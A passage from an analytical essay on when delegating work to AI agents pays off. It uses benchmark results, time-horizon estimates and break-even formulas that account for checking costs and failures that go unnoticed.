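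These results fit METR's earlier findings from inside AI companies. METR reported in June that when progress was easy to verify, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but that they were much weaker at strategic judgment. Training may be one reason, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. Tasks that a program can check are also easy to include in a benchmark, so benchmarks tend to contain the kind of work that training improves most.

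The size of the difference in practice is uncertain. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own research work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. But the extrapolated horizons are estimates based on each model's score on a general capability index, so some of the gap may come from converting scores to horizons rather than from the messiness of real work.

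### When delegation pays

An agent doesn't have to succeed most of the time to be worth using. Suppose a person needs H hours for a task. Running the agent costs a and checking its work costs c, both converted into hours of the person's pay. The agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the person notices, throws the result away and does the whole task. The expected cost is

a + c + (1−p)H

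The person would otherwise spend H hours, so delegation pays when

p > (a + c) / H

If a task takes a person 8 hours, and running the agent and checking its work together take 1.2 hours, the agent has to succeed only 15% of the time to break even. At a 60% success rate, the expected time is 4.4 hours, a little over half of what the person would need alone.

A run often costs little. The average run cost $10.79 on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, and a run of Agents' Last Exam typically costs $3 to $10. The required success rate therefore depends mainly on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Running a test suite on a program may take minutes, while checking a financial analysis can mean redoing much of it. If checking took 6 of the 8 hours, the agent would have to succeed more than 75% of the time.

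The formula treats a failed attempt as worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If a person could always repair the agent's work in 3 hours, delegation would take at most 4.2 hours, even with an agent that never fully completed a task. Average scores give some idea of how often failed attempts might be useful. In the Near-Term group of Agents' Last Exam, the best system fully completed 38.1% of the tasks but had an average score of 64.7. But as with partial credit in general, the missing third may be the hardest part to fix.

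### When nobody notices the failure

The required success rate rises quickly if some failures get past the check. Suppose the check misses a fifth of them, and each missed failure costs 40 hours in total, perhaps because other people build on a wrong number for weeks. An average failure then costs 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 40 = 14.4 hours instead of 8, and the expected cost of delegating is

1.2 + (1−p) × 14.4

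At a 60% success rate, this is 7.0 hours, so delegation saves only one hour. At 50%, it is 8.4 hours, and the person would do better to work alone. The table shows the success rate at which delegation breaks even:

| Share of failures the check misses | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 20% | 53% |
| 50% | 72% |

Missing 5% of failures nearly doubles the required rate. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index missed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures, because it accepted 17.9% of the model's projects when only 6.3% were acceptable.

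These numbers also determine how reliable an agent must be before its work can go unchecked. Suppose that checking takes 1 of the 1.2 hours. Without a check, each failure loses 40 hours, so the agent has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be faster on average than a person working alone. Checking still saves time on average until the success rate passes 96%, because an hour of checking prevents more than an hour of expected loss. Between 53% and 96%, using the agent and checking its work takes the least time on average.

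An agent that isn't fit to work unsupervised can therefore still save a lot of time. Checking its work also affects how long a task someone can hand over. Metavert reports that METR put the best public models of early 2026 at a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. If the other burdens of delegating grow in proportion to the task, a person whose check catches four fifths of the failures could delegate software tasks of nearly 12 hours and break even. Someone who doesn't check could delegate tasks of only about 1.5 hours, a difference of a factor of eight, or three doublings of the time horizon.

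Prices from the Remote Labor Index show how close the choice between an agent and a freelancer can be. The 240 projects were worth about $144,000, an average of $600 each. Suppose a run costs $150, the July limit for Claude Fable 5, and checking costs the client $60. If the client notices every failure and then hires a freelancer, the agent has to succeed 35% of the time to break even. Claude Fable 5 succeeded 15.8% of the time, so it would have lost the client money. Claude Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, brings the expected cost down to $562, saving $38 per project. But if the client misses 12% of the failures, and each of those costs $3,000, the expected cost with Claude Fable 5.2 is $731, more than hiring the freelancer from the start.
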